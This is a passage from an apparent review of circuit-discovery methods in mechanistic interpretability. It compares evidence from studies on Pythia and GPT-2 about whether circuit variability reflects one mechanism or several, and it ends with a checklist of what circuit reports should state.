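*Demystifying Variance* used task metrics for its main results because underflow, the rounding of very small numbers to zero, had made KL divergence infinite for Pythia-160M in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The problem comes from how KL was calculated. The identity used earlier for the four-token example avoids it by computing KL from the logits, without taking the logarithm of a rounded probability.

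Where the KL runs worked, they led to the same conclusions. This suggests that the task metric doesn't cause the instability, and that switching to KL won't fix it. But the paper gives no figures for those runs, and similar conclusions don't imply similar edges. Méloux and colleagues didn't vary the search metric either. They used KL divergence to evaluate finished circuits, and found that it correlated closely with disagreement in answers.

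To separate the metric's effect from sampling variation, a researcher could find circuits with KL divergence and logit difference on the same prompts, then compare their overlap with the overlap between circuits found on bootstrap samples with a single metric. If the circuits from the two metrics have an overlap of 0.5 and the bootstrap circuits have an overlap of 0.56, nearly all of the difference between the two metrics' circuits could be due to sampling. If the bootstrap overlap is 0.95, the metric is responsible for most of the difference.

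### One mechanism or many

Low overlap could mean that the model has several ways to do the task, or that a search can return different edges for the same mechanism. Two papers from 2026 favour different explanations.

Makou and colleagues argue for one mechanism in a token-copying task. The model reads five random tokens, a target, ten other tokens and the first five again, and has to produce the target. They changed only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC with KL divergence 75 times, using three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models. Every circuit did better than 100 random edge sets of the same size.

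Overlap between circuits from the same band averaged 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.38 in the largest (1.4 billion parameters). Overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model treats rare and common words differently.

The functional tests point the other way:

- A circuit was about as accurate on the prompts of another sample from its band as on its own, with a ratio between 0.99 and 1.02.
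- Edges found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands almost as much as on their own, by 81–97% as much. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three samples.
- In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strictest common core and the full circuit.

Two circuits can be equally accurate but compute the answer differently, so the attention patterns are better evidence of a shared mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the token to be copied belonged to the core common to every condition. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy or to recall a memorised answer depending on a cue, and their tests distinguished the two mechanisms. The evidence for a single copying mechanism is therefore strong at the level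 of connections between components, but the study didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a task has no unique circuit. Instead of repeating a search and seeing what changed, they learned a set of edge masks for IOI in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. Both circuits preferred the right name on every prompt:

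| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The search found about twice that many shared edges even though it penalised them, so some of them may be hard to replace.

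The larger problem is in the last row of the table, where the model without circuit A does no better than guessing between two names, even though it still has 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges. If B were an independent mechanism working in the intact model, removing A should preserve much of the behaviour. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or B gives the right answer only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, so the low accuracy is partly a result of the method.

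The test of the circuits was also lenient. It set all excluded edges to zero and required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, so both circuits could pass even if their outputs differed widely from the model's, and from each other's, in KL divergence. Learning masks with zero ablation had already achieved some success on a network with shuffled weights, which had no mechanism to recover.

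Chen and colleagues also report 20 different circuits for IOI and one with only three edges. The three-edge circuit can't be a compressed version of the human-found route, because a path of three edges from the embeddings to the output passes through only two components, and the human-found route needs three: duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads. The smaller circuit may be a real alternative in GPT-2, or a shortcut that the search built from available parts.

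Their results show that more than one set of edges can be sparse and perfectly accurate. They are weaker evidence that the intact model runs many separate mechanisms at once. The two papers also disagree less than their interpretations suggest, because repeated ACDC runs show how much an ordinary search varies, while the overlap penalty shows how different a circuit can be and still pass. A better test of whether GPT-2 uses both circuits A and B would be to run them on matched corrupted activations and compare their attention patterns with those of the intact model.

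### What to report

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that offers one way to report a circuit. The library saves each result as a record of the task, the model, the search algorithm, the level of detail (whole components or neurons), the score of every component and the search settings. It then runs six checks rather than relying on a single faithfulness score, because the choice of ablation can change which of two methods ranks higher. A further check measures how much the circuit varies between searches.

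Seth and colleagues describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across resamples, which seems to contradict Méloux and colleagues. The level of detail at which circuits are compared may partly explain the difference, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. A stability figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is based on edges or components.

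For someone else to repeat and judge a result, the report should state:

- **The prompts:** their number, the templates and the share of each, and how the researcher made the corrupted versions.
- **The intervention:** the replacement values, the direction of patching and the token positions.
- **The metrics:** one for the search and one for the final test, with the order of averaging and dividing, and the numerical precision.
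- **The search:** the algorithm, the threshold or target size, the order of testing if it matters, and the scores of the excluded edges as well as the selected ones.
- **The level of the test:** whether it keeps only the selected edges or every outgoing edge of the selected components. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, this choice raised the accuracy of the common core from 12% to 97%.
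- **The stability:** the mean and spread of the overlap across resamples, the size of each circuit, and how often each edge appears. Keeping the edges that appear in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the copying study.
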